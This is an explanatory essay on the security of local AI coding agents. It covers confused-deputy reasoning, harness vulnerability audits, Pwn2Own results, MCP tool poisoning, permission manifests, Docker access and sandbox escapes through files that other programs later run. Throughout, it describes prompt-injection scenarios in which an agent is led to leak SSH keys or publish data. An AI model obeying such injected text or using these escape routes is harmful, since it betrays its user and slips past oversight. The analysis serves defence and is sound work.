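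Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler has its own capability for the statistics file. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't pass one to the compiler. The photo picker on a phone works in much the same way, because choosing a picture also grants access to it.

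### Does an injected agent fit the description?

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose Maya's agent reads a web page containing an instruction to send her SSH key to a stranger, and the model follows it. The agent is clearly a confused deputy. *Confused Deputy*, a forum post about Hardy's case, gives a narrower condition, in which the requester passes the program a file name with no permission attached and the system silently supplies the program's own. The agent meets this condition too, because the stranger can name Maya's key but needs her harness's permission to open it.

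Hardy's compiler had two kinds of authority. Its code correctly separated their purposes, with one part writing statistics and another writing debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority each part was using. The harness, by contrast, has only Maya's authority, and the confusion arises because the model treats the page's text as part of her request. Tymshare's system call would not help, because some part of the agent would still have to determine whose wishes each action served.

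Hardy's remedy reduces ambient authority, which limits what an injected agent can reach but doesn't stop it from being misled into misusing the access it still has. If Maya's harness had capabilities only for the project folder, the instruction on the page could still name her key, but the harness couldn't open it. The remedy would not protect anything she had handed over for the task. If the agent needs to read a file of customer complaints and post to a public issue tracker, an injected instruction can make it publish the complaints using two permissions that Maya granted deliberately.

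Some bugs in the harness itself resemble Hardy's case more closely. For example, a file tool that should stay inside the project folder might accept a path that leads out of it. Like Hardy's compiler, the tool receives a file name as ordinary input and opens the file with authority that nobody meant it to use for that purpose. This can happen without any confusion about instructions.

### Ordinary bugs in privileged software

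The harness code between the model's output and the operating system includes a parser, a dispatcher that selects tools, a loader for skills (add-on packages of instructions and code), a component that saves memories, and the permission checks. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that all of this code runs with the same privileges, so no internal boundary stops a fault in one part from affecting the rest. A single missing check can therefore expose the user's whole account.

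Li and colleagues found a related weakness when they tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The harnesses put access checks in individual tools rather than around the whole process, so a rule in one tool doesn't limit what the agent can do with another. For example, a write that the file tool refuses may still succeed through the shell. Their larger comparison found that agents lacked 65 of 116 protections and functions described in operating-system textbooks. That total is less useful than the finding about file writes and is hard to interpret, since a program with one user may not need everything that a shared computer does.

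Zhang and colleagues collected all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. That number depends partly on how many people examine the code and how readily the maintainers publish what they find, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw is less secure than its competitors. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) used the US National Vulnerability Database to confirm four patched flaws in commercial products, including two in Claude Code. Both Claude Code flaws let a malicious project run code or steal data before the user had agreed to trust its folder. Rashidi chose the four as examples and did not attempt a full count.

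### The ClawAudit study

Zhang and colleagues examined whether automated tools could find such flaws in a harness's source code. They first diagrammed how data moves through OpenClaw and marked three places where untrusted data meets something privileged: where user input enters, where the harness hands work to tools and skills, and where it contacts the network. They then applied STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that Microsoft popularised. They left out denial of service, which mostly appears only when a program runs, and repudiation, which concerns the integrity of logs. They split tampering into two categories because code that guards the prompt does not guard the execution of commands. This left five categories, each with a boundary where the harness should make a particular check.

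| Category | Check at the boundary | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? | Outside text contaminates the agent's saved memory |
| Tool and skill execution | Is this value safe to pass to the executor? | Part of an argument runs as a command |
| Permission and isolation | Does this action stay within its folder, sandbox or size limit? | A path or link leads out of the project folder |
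| Network and communication | Is this address, log entry or error message safe to send out? | A password or token appears in a log |
| Authentication and authorisation | May this caller use this function? | A function runs without checking who called it |

The resulting system, ClawAudit, adds 47 rules to Semgrep and 30 queries to CodeQL, two existing programs for analysing source code. Three of the Semgrep rules cover web-page flaws outside the five categories. Semgrep looks for patterns in the code's structure, while CodeQL turns the code into a database and runs queries on it, so it is better at detecting a check in a separate helper function.

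Testing required the code as it stood before each flaw was fixed. The researchers discarded 130 of the 602 advisories because they could not identify the fix, and another 26 because the affected files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan. That left 446, of which the maintainers had rated 12 critical and 134 high in severity. Authorisation bypass was the largest class, with 77 advisories. According to an appendix, the database used to find fixes had a usable link for only 365 advisories, and the paper doesn't explain how the benchmark came to include 446.

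The team wrote the rules using the 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026. They collected the other 217 only after finishing the rules, and tested on them once. They measured recall, the share of known flaws that a tool finds. With its standard rules, Semgrep found 47 of the 217 flaws (21.7%), and adding ClawAudit raised this to 145 (66.8%). CodeQL went from 30 (13.8%) to 163 (75.1%). With ClawAudit, the two tools scored similarly on the 229 earlier advisories, at 65.5% and 79.0% respectively, so the rules were not simply fitted to the code they came from.

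Standard rules do badly because they were written for conventional web applications. None of Semgrep's roughly 2,815 standard rules caught any of the 15 flaws in which a harness follows a link to a file outside the permitted folder. With ClawAudit's rules, Semgrep and CodeQL each caught 13. The new rules did much worse on incomplete lists of forbidden items, finding 6 of 16 with Semgrep and 8 with CodeQL, because a tool can detect a missing entry only if its rules specify what the list should contain.

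The recall figures come from a lenient test, however. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as found if the tool flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed, and the test material contained only those files. A rule that flagged every file would have scored 100%. ClawAudit also flags far more code than the standard rules. On a full copy of OpenClaw from 5 June 2026 (16,433 source files), CodeQL produced 3,756 findings with ClawAudit and 216 without it, although 21 of the 104 standard queries did not finish within the four-hour limit. The larger number of findings probably explains some of the rise in recall.

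Most of those extra findings appear to be false alarms. The team checked 25 findings from each program on the June code, and only three in each sample were correct, a precision of 12%. One person did the checking and counted a finding as correct if the code matched the weakness the rule described, whether or not anyone could exploit it. All six correct findings came from narrow rules, but broad rules produce most of the alarms, so precision across the full list could be lower. ClawAudit could help a specialist willing to read about eight findings for each real one, but it isn't ready to run unattended. The study covers only OpenClaw, so it doesn't estimate how many flaws remain in Codex or Claude Code.

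### Why a better model leaves these bugs in place

Many of these flaws would remain dangerous even if the model recognised and refused malicious instructions, because the faulty code runs before the model receives any input, after it has replied, or without involving it. If the harness loads a skill's setup code before checking permissions, malicious code can do damage before the model has a chance to refuse. If a function doesn't check who is calling it, an attacker can call it directly, bypassing the model. The harness can also expose an access token by writing it into an error message, even when the model has made no mistake.

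Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate this point. They cite three OpenClaw flaws as attacks whose text never reaches the model, but in one of them the harness inserts a folder's name into the system prompt, which the model reads. A model that ignored odd instructions in folder names would reduce the harm from that flaw. A good model can also help when a tool has a weakness that only a strange argument would trigger, since it is less likely to produce one. In general, the model's behaviour matters most for the first two categories in the table and least for the last, where the attacker may bypass the model completely.

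### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Better evidence about the commercial products comes from Pwn2Own, a contest in which security researchers attack fully updated software for prize money. The security company Trend Micro runs the contest through its Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of new vulnerabilities and passes them on to vendors. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) introduced coding agents as a new category, with prizes of up to $40,000 each for Claude Code and Codex and $30,000 for Cursor.

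According to the Zero Day Initiative, the contest rules required an attack to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, and reach the agent through a common use of it. The attack then had to run the contestant's code outside the agent's sandbox and permission limits. The agents ran on Windows 11 or macOS with default settings, including for sandboxing, and without any mode that skips permission requests. Jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary, misuse of intended functions, and flaws in third-party extensions didn't count. Contestants could, however, rely on several interactions between the user and the agent.

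*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reported the first day's results on 14 May, and further posts by Childs covered the second and third days. The table combines the results from all three days. A "collision" is an attack that worked on stage but used a flaw the vendor or organiser already knew about.

| Target | Attempts | New flaw | Collision | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
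| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven attempts worked. The results show that all of these products had exploitable flaws in their default configuration in May 2026. They don't measure how often attackers succeed in general, because contestants prepare for weeks and enter when they have something that works, and the organiser chose from a record number of submissions.

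All three attacks on Claude Code succeeded, so the table also doesn't show that it was safer than Codex. The attacks counted as collisions because someone had already reported or used the same flaws, which affects the prize but would not have protected a user whose copy was still vulnerable.

The contest leaves the model's role unclear. An agent that opens a malicious repository may fail because the model follows an instruction in it, because the harness mishandles a file, or both, and the daily results give at most a short label for each flaw. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), by a researcher who took part in some of the disclosures, traces the problems in all three coding agents to similar causes. The agents depend on common developer tools that can do more than is now safe, and they ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. This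 fits the account of ambient authority above, since a powerful tool is more dangerous when it runs with access to everything its user can reach, but outsiders can't check the diagnosis without the technical details.

The Zero Day Initiative kept coding agents as a category for its next contest, in Ireland, with updated rules. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026), a team from Ikotas Labs exploited Codex on the first day, 6 October 2026, with a single argument injection flaw, which lets outside data change a command's options. The same team had exploited Codex in Berlin less than five months earlier. Pwn2Own pays full prizes only for flaws that are new to the vendor, so the team presumably used a different flaw this time.

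## Bridges between the harness and local resources

A harness opens many files and starts many programs itself, but it reaches other resources through a bridge, which is a helper program, an extension or a network channel. Maya's harness may have no code of its own for querying a database or pressing a button in her signed-in browser, so another program must do it. That program has its own permissions and acts on requests from elsewhere, much like Hardy's compiler. Its safety depends largely on how it identifies the caller and which requests it accepts.

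### One question to a local database

A common bridge for coding agents is a local MCP server, often a small program on the user's computer that provides tools to a harness. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, notes that the protocol's original setting was a single AI application communicating with a local process. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, although automated builds probably account for many of them.

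Suppose Maya asks her agent how many orders the shop took last week. The orders are in a database on her workstation, and she has installed an MCP server that can query it.

The harness starts this helper as a child process, using a command from its settings. It connects to the helper's standard input and output, the streams through which a program normally receives typed text and prints results. The protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, requires each message to be one line of structured text and forbids either side from writing anything else to these streams. The harness then requests a list of tools, and the helper replies with each tool's name, plain-language description and arguments. The harness passes the list to the model. Here, it contains one tool, which counts the orders between two dates.

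The model replies to Maya's question with a tool call containing last week's dates. The harness applies its permission rules and writes the call to the helper's input. The helper turns the dates into a query, logs in to the database with its own username and password, and writes the count to its output. The harness adds the count to the context, and the model's next reply gives Maya the number.

The query contains nothing about Maya, her question or the model, so the database can check only the helper's account. Any other checks have to happen before or after the query runs.

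| Point in the request | Who can check | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The harness starts the helper | Maya and the harness | Whether she agreed to run this program, in this version |
| The tool list arrives | Harness | Whether any description has changed since she approved the helper |
| The model requests a call | Harness | Whether this tool may run with these arguments, or needs her approval |
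| The call reaches the helper | Helper | Whether the caller is the harness, and whether the arguments are valid |
| The helper queries the database | Database | Whether the helper's account may run this query on these tables |
| The result comes back | Harness | Whether this data may go to the model's provider |

For the first of these checks, the Model Context Protocol requires one-click installation to show the user the exact command, without truncation, before it runs. The check on the tool list is needed because of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions for the model. Maya may never read the descriptions, but the model receives all of them. A helper's descriptions can also be harmless at first and change after she comes to rely on it.

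*From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a 2026 paper on checks of this kind, separates the reason for a request from the permission to carry it out. In the paper's example, a user may read a calendar note, while outside text contains an instruction for the agent to forward a secret. That instruction explains why the agent might make the request, but it gives nobody the right to the secret. The paper recommends checking the operation that would actually run, the authenticated caller, the resource after the system has resolved its name, and the permissions that apply. Checking the resolved resource would catch a path that appears to stay in the project folder but leads out of it.

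### What a local connection proves

A helper that uses standard streams has good evidence of who is calling, because the harness started it and holds the other end of its input, so other programs normally can't write to it. The client's name in each request is much weaker evidence, because the client fills it in. The example request in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post gives the name "my-app", which any other program could also send. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, so a helper that used to check its caller once per session now has to check every request.

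Some helpers listen on a network port instead, for example so that several programs can share them. If the port accepts only local connections, other computers can't reach it directly, but ports don't belong to accounts as files do. On the workstation Maya shares with Tom, his programs can connect to her helper's port even though they can't read her SSH key. Her own programs can connect too, including a game she downloaded and the tests of a project she is trying out.

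Her web browser is also a local program, and a web page can sometimes make it send requests to a local port. *Atlas survey* (2026), a summary of an earlier version of the specification, therefore tells developers to check the Origin header, where the browser names the website a request came from. This check helps against web pages but not against ordinary programs, which can put anything in that header.

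A local socket, a channel that appears in the file system, is better because the helper can learn from the operating system which account is at the other end and reject connections from Tom's. Another option is a random token in a file that only Maya's account can read. The token shows that the caller runs under her account, but every program she runs can read the file, so the caller may not be her harness.

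Identifying the harness by a visible feature of its process can fail. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes an adapter for Codex that identified the callers of its tool relay too loosely, so untrusted code in the sandbox could use tools outside the sandbox without the model requesting them. Version 1.0.29 fixed this by requiring a short-lived, one-time authorisation for the exact tool and input the model had requested. *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, records a flaw with the same cause in the adapter for OpenCode, fixed in version 1.0.28.

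The remedy checks whether the model made this particular call, which is more useful than checking what the calling process looks like. It still can't establish that Maya wanted the call. If the model has followed an instruction in a web page, the request does come from the model and passes every check on the caller. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* identifies a related limit, which is that permission for a single call does not show whether an ordinary argument contains sensitive material, such as the customer complaints that Maya's agent could publish. Tighter rules on arguments can also block legitimate variations of a request.

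A helper can also request confirmation from the user. Under the new protocol version, it responds to a call with a request for user input, and the harness repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company quoted in the Model Context Protocol post, wants to use this before queries that delete data. The answer reaches the helper through the harness, so the helper can't verify that a person gave it. If the harness is sound, confirmation protects against a misled model, but it doesn't protect against a faulty harness or an impostor.

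The same post recommends that helpers track ongoing work by giving the model a reference to pass back in later calls. The reference shouldn't work as a password, because it is part of the context, which goes to the provider.

### Editors, browsers, the screen and remote channels

Other bridges differ in where the authority is and what the user can observe. The table describes typical designs, and individual products vary.

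| Bridge | Process with the authority | How it identifies the caller | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor extension | The editor's extension process | A private channel or a token | Proposed edits in the editor |
| Browser extension | The browser, with the user's signed-in sessions | The extension's identity, plus its link to the harness | Activity in a tab, if it is in view |
| Embedded browser | The coding tool that contains it | Internal messages within the tool | A preview pane |
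| Accessibility interface | The harness, and the application it controls | A system permission for the harness | Buttons and text changing on the screen |
| Remote-control channel | The harness on the desktop | The user's account, and sometimes an enrolled device | The session on both devices |
| Connection from a hosted harness | A worker on the user's machine | Credentials shared with the provider | Possibly nothing on that machine |

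An editor extension can give the harness the open file, the selected text and the editor's error messages. It can also show the user a proposed edit beside the original before they accept it. It offers a narrower set of actions than a shell, but in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, extensions run with the editor's permissions, which are usually those of the user's account. A fault in an extension can therefore expose far more than the open file.

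The main risk with a browser extension comes from signed-in accounts. If the extension presses Send in Maya's webmail, the mail service receives a request with her cookies and can't reliably distinguish it from her own click. Chrome can restrict which extensions may start a particular helper program on the computer. This identifies the extension to the helper, but when the harness sends a request through the helper to the extension, the extension still depends on how the helper identified the harness.

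Some browsers have a built-in assistant. Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* contrasts Microsoft's Edge Copilot, where a privileged page inside the browser hosts a remote web application, with Brave's Leo, which is part of the browser's own interface. Edge must ensure that only the intended remote application can use the privileged page. In both designs, a model on a server receives material from inside the browser.

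A browser agent can undermine the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. An agent that reads two tabs in the same session can carry information between them even if the browser keeps the pages apart. The security company Trail of Bits exploited weak isolation in several browsers with built-in agents, and its attacks included leaks of data between sites. The company's *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares these attacks to older ones on the web in which one site misuses a user's access to another.

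Coding tools now contain browsers too, mainly so that an agent can preview and test what it builds. Forever Security found flaws in the browsers inside Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. The flaws let a page or local file reach beyond the browser or show a false address. Cursor received a fix on 1 October 2026 and Copilot on 13 October, but Codex and VS Code had none as of 29 October. Anthropic declined Forever's report on Claude Desktop but accepted one from another company, and Help Net Security does not list the Claude Desktop flaw as still open.

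The vendors had relaxed ordinary browser rules so the agent could preview local projects or read tabs. Anthropic and Microsoft rejected Forever's reports because the user had already agreed to trust the project folder. That reasoning is weak for flaws that expose the rest of the disk, since trusting a project doesn't require giving its pages access to an SSH key stored elsewhere.

Operating systems provide accessibility interfaces for screen readers and similar aids. Through them, a program can list the buttons and text in other applications and operate the buttons. A harness can therefore press a button by name instead of working out its position from a screenshot. On macOS, the user approves this access for each program, and the approval covers the whole desktop. Claude Code separately asks for permission to use a particular application, but the harness enforces that limit, not macOS.

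An application controlled by the harness acts with its own permissions, so a harness that can't open a protected folder might get its files by operating a file manager that can. The operating system has checked both programs, but neither check covers one program operating the other. A user watching the screen may notice, unless the window is behind another one.

Anthropic's Remote Control and self-hosted sandboxes use outbound connections, so the user's machine doesn't need a port open to inbound ones. But instructions still come back over those connections. In a self-hosted sandbox, the worker can authenticate Anthropic's service, but authentication doesn't show whether a tool call began with an employee's request or with text in a web page. The worker may also run in the background on an unattended machine, so the machine's owner needs a log of the calls.

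### How common flaws are in MCP servers

Hasan, Li and colleagues collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers in March 2025. Their paper, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), reports conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%, with each percentage calculated from a subset of those servers.

To check for conventional vulnerabilities, the researchers kept only the 583 servers whose projects had at least ten stars, which are bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The code analysis program SonarQube flagged 42 of them, or 7.2%. The most common problem was exposed credentials, such as access keys written into the code, which affected 3.6% of the servers. SonarQube flagged none of the servers that companies maintain for their own products.

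Some of these flaws may not matter on a laptop. Five projects had more than five findings each, and 85% of those were in configuration files for deploying software. All five were larger applications that had added MCP to existing functions, so a user who runs only the helper may never use the affected parts.

The tool-poisoning figure comes from a much smaller sample, because the scanner needed each server installed and running. Hasan and colleagues picked 83 servers at random, could scan 73, and found tool poisoning in four (5.5%). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 13%. The scanner also examined only the tools' descriptions. The researchers found by hand a notes server that required access to the entire disk and another server that approved sensitive operations automatically, and the scanner had flagged neither problem.

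*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, shows how much such results depend on the scanner. The researchers collected 64,611 different MCP servers and got more than 37,000 running so they could test them. Existing scanners labelled 96.89% of servers risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct, and the scanners often disagreed with each other.

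The studies that reported 5.5% and 96.89% used different tools and counted different things, so the rise doesn't mean that MCP servers became far more dangerous in a year. The actual share of dangerous servers is still unknown. A warning that applies to nearly every server does little to help a user choose one, and a scan that finds no problems can still miss excessive permissions. These are good reasons to limit what a server can do even if it appears safe.

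### Narrower tools and permissions

The tool in Maya's example can only count orders between two dates. If an injected instruction misleads the model, the worst it can do with this tool is request the wrong count. A tool that accepts any database query would answer many more of her questions, but it could also read customers' addresses or delete orders if the helper's account allows it. A compromise is to offer general queries through a database account that can only read certain tables. The agent can then answer new questions without a new tool for each, and the database blocks any deletion.

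*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts helpers without changing their code. It attaches a manifest to each helper, listing the kinds of access the helper needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. The categories adapt Android's permissions to desktop computers.

When the agent starts the helper, the user narrows these general categories to specific permissions, such as read access to one folder or connections to one website. AgentBound then runs the helper in a container that allows only the access the user approved. Suppose one helper reads a project's source code and another fetches documentation from a website. If a poisoned description tells the model to erase the code and send a copy to a stranger, the first helper can't change the code, and the second can't connect to the stranger's site.

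Most of the protection comes from naming the particular folder, variable and website a server can access, because the general categories alone would not protect much. Of the manifests generated for 296 popular servers, 83.1% included outgoing connections, 79.6% included reading environment variables, and 74.1% included reading files. At least 36.8% of the servers therefore need all three, which is enough to read a secret and send it away.

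Developers are unlikely to write thousands of manifests by hand, so the researchers had a language model generate them from source code. They report 80.9% accuracy, based on a survey of 96 projects, but about three quarters of the maintainers did not respond. The paper's percentages correspond to 17 manifests accepted, four rejected and four still under discussion. The accuracy figure is the share accepted among the 21 settled cases.

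A comparison with manifests written by two of the researchers is better evidence. Of the manifests generated for 48 servers, 28 matched the researchers' versions exactly. The other 20 contained 29 differences, 23 of which were capabilities the generator had left out. Such omissions can stop a helper from working, but they don't give it excess access.

To test AgentBound's protection, Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH key. Without restrictions, the server succeeded. With network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with access to the key file blocked, it could not read the key. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks in eight, failed to block them in five, and blocked only some of the attacks in the remaining server, which combined several.

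AgentBound's failures mostly involved actions that the permissions allowed, or attacks aimed only at the model. In one case, the description of a server that gave the time included an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server. Both servers stayed within their own permissions, so AgentBound had nothing to block. As with Hardy's capabilities, a misled model can still misuse the access the user granted.

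AgentBound added less than a millisecond to ordinary operations on average, and about 90 to 430 milliseconds to each server's start. Both delays are small compared with the time a model takes to reply. But AgentBound installs a server's package inside the container before it restricts the network, so installation code runs with unrestricted network access. Also, only one tester approved the permissions, so the tests provide little evidence about whether ordinary users would choose equally narrow ones.

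A helper can also keep credentials away from the model, as the proxy in Managed Agents does. In Maya's example, only the helper needs the database password, so the password never has to enter the model's context.

The password's safety depends on where the helper gets it, though. According to *Atlas survey*, helpers that use standard streams take their credentials from environment variables. If the harness sets these variables from its own settings file, its shell tool can probably read the password in that file. The password is safer in the operating system's credential store, if the store can limit which programs may retrieve it, or under a separate account that runs the helper. AgentBound addresses a related problem by giving each container only the variables its user has approved, so a weather helper doesn't receive the database password.

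Hiding the password well doesn't prevent misuse of the helper, because any program that can call the helper can use the password's access without knowing the password, including a harness acting on an injected instruction. If Maya's helper logs in with an account that can read only order dates, a misdirected call could reveal how busy the shop was, but it couldn't expose customers' addresses or change an order.

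## Effects that other local programs carry out

A harness calls a bridge, but other programs on the computer may act on an agent's work without a call from the harness. For example, an agent saves a file in the project folder, as its rules allow. The user's editor or build tool later reads the file and does something the agent could not have done itself.

### Running, writing and later use

What an agent can reach depends on the programs it runs, the data it writes, and what other programs later do with that data. A sandbox treats these three differently.

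The commands an agent runs are child processes of the harness, so the harness can limit them. OpenAI says that when Codex runs Git, a package manager or a test runner, that program inherits Codex's sandbox. A sandbox normally controls where an agent can write files but not what it puts in them. The user or the operating system starts the programs that later use those files. These programs don't descend from the harness, so they don't inherit its sandbox, and they read the files with their own permissions.

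Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) make nearly the same division in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. They work at Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for agents. They say the most interesting failures occur in later use, which they call "host trust".

### A build step that needs the network

Suppose Maya's shop program needs current exchange rates, and she asks Codex to make the build download them. Codex adds a download command to the project's build configuration, a file listing the commands that turn the source code into a working program, and runs the build to test the change. The command fails because, as of May 2026, Codex's sandbox has no network access by default. Codex reports that it could not test the download. Later, Maya runs the build with the shortcut in VS Code, and the download works.

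Every process in this example runs under Maya's account. The table gives the rest.

| Step | Process | Policy in force | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex edits the build file | The harness, or a command it starts | Codex may write inside the project folder | A tool call in the session transcript, and a change that Git can show |
| Codex runs the build | The build tool, started by the harness | Codex's sandbox, with no network | The command and its error, in the transcript |
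| Maya runs the build in VS Code | The build tool, started by the editor | Her earlier decision to trust the folder | Output in the editor's terminal panel |
| The new command fetches the list | A download program, started by the build tool | Only the limits of her account | The downloaded file |

The same command was blocked in the morning and allowed in the afternoon, when a different program started the build. Nothing else changed, including the file that contained the command and the account used.

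No single record covers the whole sequence. Codex's transcript ends before the download, and the editor's output doesn't show who wrote the command. Codex's optional logging for companies, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes as off by default, covers only Codex's own events, such as approvals and tool results. To connect the download to the agent, someone would have to compare the transcript, the Git history and the time of the build.

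Maya wanted this download, but if an injected instruction had led the agent to add another command to the file, her shortcut would have run that command too, with access to the network and her SSH key.

A build can also reveal files that an agent isn't allowed to open. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes an attempt to hide part of a research program's source code from a coding agent, because what the agent reads is sent off the machine, while still letting the compiler read it. But the agent and the build run under the same user account, and a build file that the agent can edit could print the protected code in output that the agent sees. The researchers therefore had to include the build files, along with the kernel and the compiler, among the parts of the system that must be trustworthy.

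### Why project files are hard to sort into data and programs

Letting an agent write data freely but requiring permission to write programs would stop almost all useful work in a software project, because source code is a program that someone can run later. The rule would also miss many files that look like settings but can start programs.

Opening a project folder in a code editor can be enough to run part of its contents. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* gives several examples from VS Code. A project can contain task definitions, which run scripts. Its settings can specify the location of a program, such as the one that checks code for mistakes, and changing that location makes the editor run a different program. Some shells run files from the folder they open in. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide*, an extension that supports a programming language may also need to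 run the project's code to provide its features.

Whether a file is a program depends on what reads it. A search tool treats a settings file as text, but an editor may run a command from it. Raising a version number in a list of dependencies may bring in new code that runs during the next installation. A harness that inspects a file as the agent writes it can't fully determine what the file will do, because that depends on which other programs and extensions Maya has installed.

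Editors deal with this by asking the user whether to trust the folder as a whole. VS Code opens an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode that disables tasks, debugging and many extensions until the user marks the folder as trusted. *Worktree Trust* describes a similar mode in the Zed editor that also blocks MCP servers.

### Background services with more authority than the user

Some local programs can do more than the user's account can, and an agent may be able to send them requests. A common example on developers' computers is Docker, which runs programs in containers to separate them from the rest of the system. A background service called the Docker daemon creates and manages the containers. When a user types a Docker command, a small client program passes the request to the daemon, usually through a local socket.

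According to Docker's security documentation, the daemon runs with root privileges unless it is set up in "rootless" mode. Root privileges let a process change nearly anything on the system. Whoever controls the daemon can request a container that shares folders with the host computer, or even the host's entire file system, which the container can then alter without restriction. Docker therefore advises letting only trusted users control the daemon.

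If Maya's account has permission to use the Docker socket on the Linux workstation she shares with Tom, she and any program she runs, including an agent's harness, can reach his private files through a container. Access to the Docker daemon effectively gives access to the whole machine. Docker Desktop, the version for Mac and Windows, runs the daemon in a virtual machine, which makes access to the computer less direct, but containers can still use folders the user shares with them.

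A sandbox around the agent's commands doesn't limit what the daemon does. The agent runs only the client. The daemon, which was running before the session began, starts the container, so the container gets its permissions from the daemon, not the agent's sandbox. The daemon can therefore act as a confused deputy, because it handles a request from Maya the same way as one caused by an injected instruction. To prevent this, the sandbox has to block access to the daemon's socket.

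Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing Claude Code's sandbox to use the Docker socket would effectively grant access to the host. In the same document, as of May 2026, Anthropic says Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox and suggests a setting that runs Docker commands outside it. Using that setting creates much the same exposure, with only Claude Code's permission rules limiting the agent's access to the Docker daemon. Codex users who turn on network access can also turn on a proxy, which is off by default and blocks local sockets except those the user lists.

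Rootless mode would again prevent the agent from reaching Tom's files. But it would not restore the agent's sandbox, which was supposed to let it write only in the project folder, because a rootless daemon running under Maya's account can still open everything that belongs to her. Cohen and colleagues note that developers often run other services with similar problems, including package managers, build services, device emulators and local databases.

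### Has a sandbox failed if the agent never left it?

In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues concluded from work on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity that in almost every case an agent could get around its sandbox by writing something that a trusted program outside it would later run, load or accept as safe.

They list seven reports to the vendors. The five about Cursor, Codex or Gemini CLI led to fixes, including some in Cursor 3.0.0 and Codex 0.95.0, and OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw. Google gave a lower rating to the two flaws reported in Antigravity, its agentic code editor, because it considered them difficult to exploit. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them. Pillar has a commercial interest in the subject, since its product monitors for this kind of later use. But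 the vendors accepted the reports as valid, and according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, another security company, Cymulate, had described a similar pattern earlier in the year.

Cohen and colleagues go further and argue that an agent was never in a sandbox if it can write what other systems will later take as input. Taken literally, this means no coding agent is sandboxed, because someone will run the code it writes. It would also fail to distinguish sandboxes that stop the agent's own commands from sending an SSH key to a stranger from those that don't. That distinction is worth keeping, even if the agent could still leak the key through the editor.

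A narrower and more plausible version of the claim is that a sandbox fails if it doesn't prevent what its users reasonably expect it to prevent. Vendors have encouraged broad expectations. Anthropic, for example, tells users that the sandbox keeps their system secure even if a prompt injection manipulates Claude Code. Someone who believes this will not care whether the harness or the editor read the stolen key. An attacker who can choose what the agent writes loses little by waiting for the editor to open the file. Anthropic itself lists later execution of files the agent writes among the sandbox's limitations. Its examples, system folders and the user's shell settings, are outside the project, but the same reasoning applies to a file inside the project if another program runs it.

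The usual reply is that development tools have always carried this risk. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026) reports that a team member made a version of this argument in February, in response to attacks that used malicious repositories. He argued that an editor like this has to run code from the folder to compile it, test it and complete what the programmer types. In his view, folder trust is the protection, and someone who trusts a malicious folder would be vulnerable even with automatic tasks disabled. Google used similar reasoning for its lower rating, assuming a developer who falls for a trick or trusts a repository containing a hidden instruction.

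The mechanism is old, as the reply says, and it would be unreasonable to hold the maker of a coding agent responsible for every program that might read one of the agent's files. But when users decide to trust a folder, they are judging the people who wrote the project, and the agent starts writing to the folder after that decision. Maya may have judged her colleagues' code correctly on Monday. If the agent follows an instruction from a web page on Tuesday and changes a task definition, the folder is still on VS Code's list of trusted folders.

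The protection is weaker still for agents inside the editor. VS Code doesn't run its own agents in a restricted folder, so anyone using one has already allowed the project's files to start programs. However, Maya can leave the folder restricted in the editor while an agent in a separate terminal edits it.

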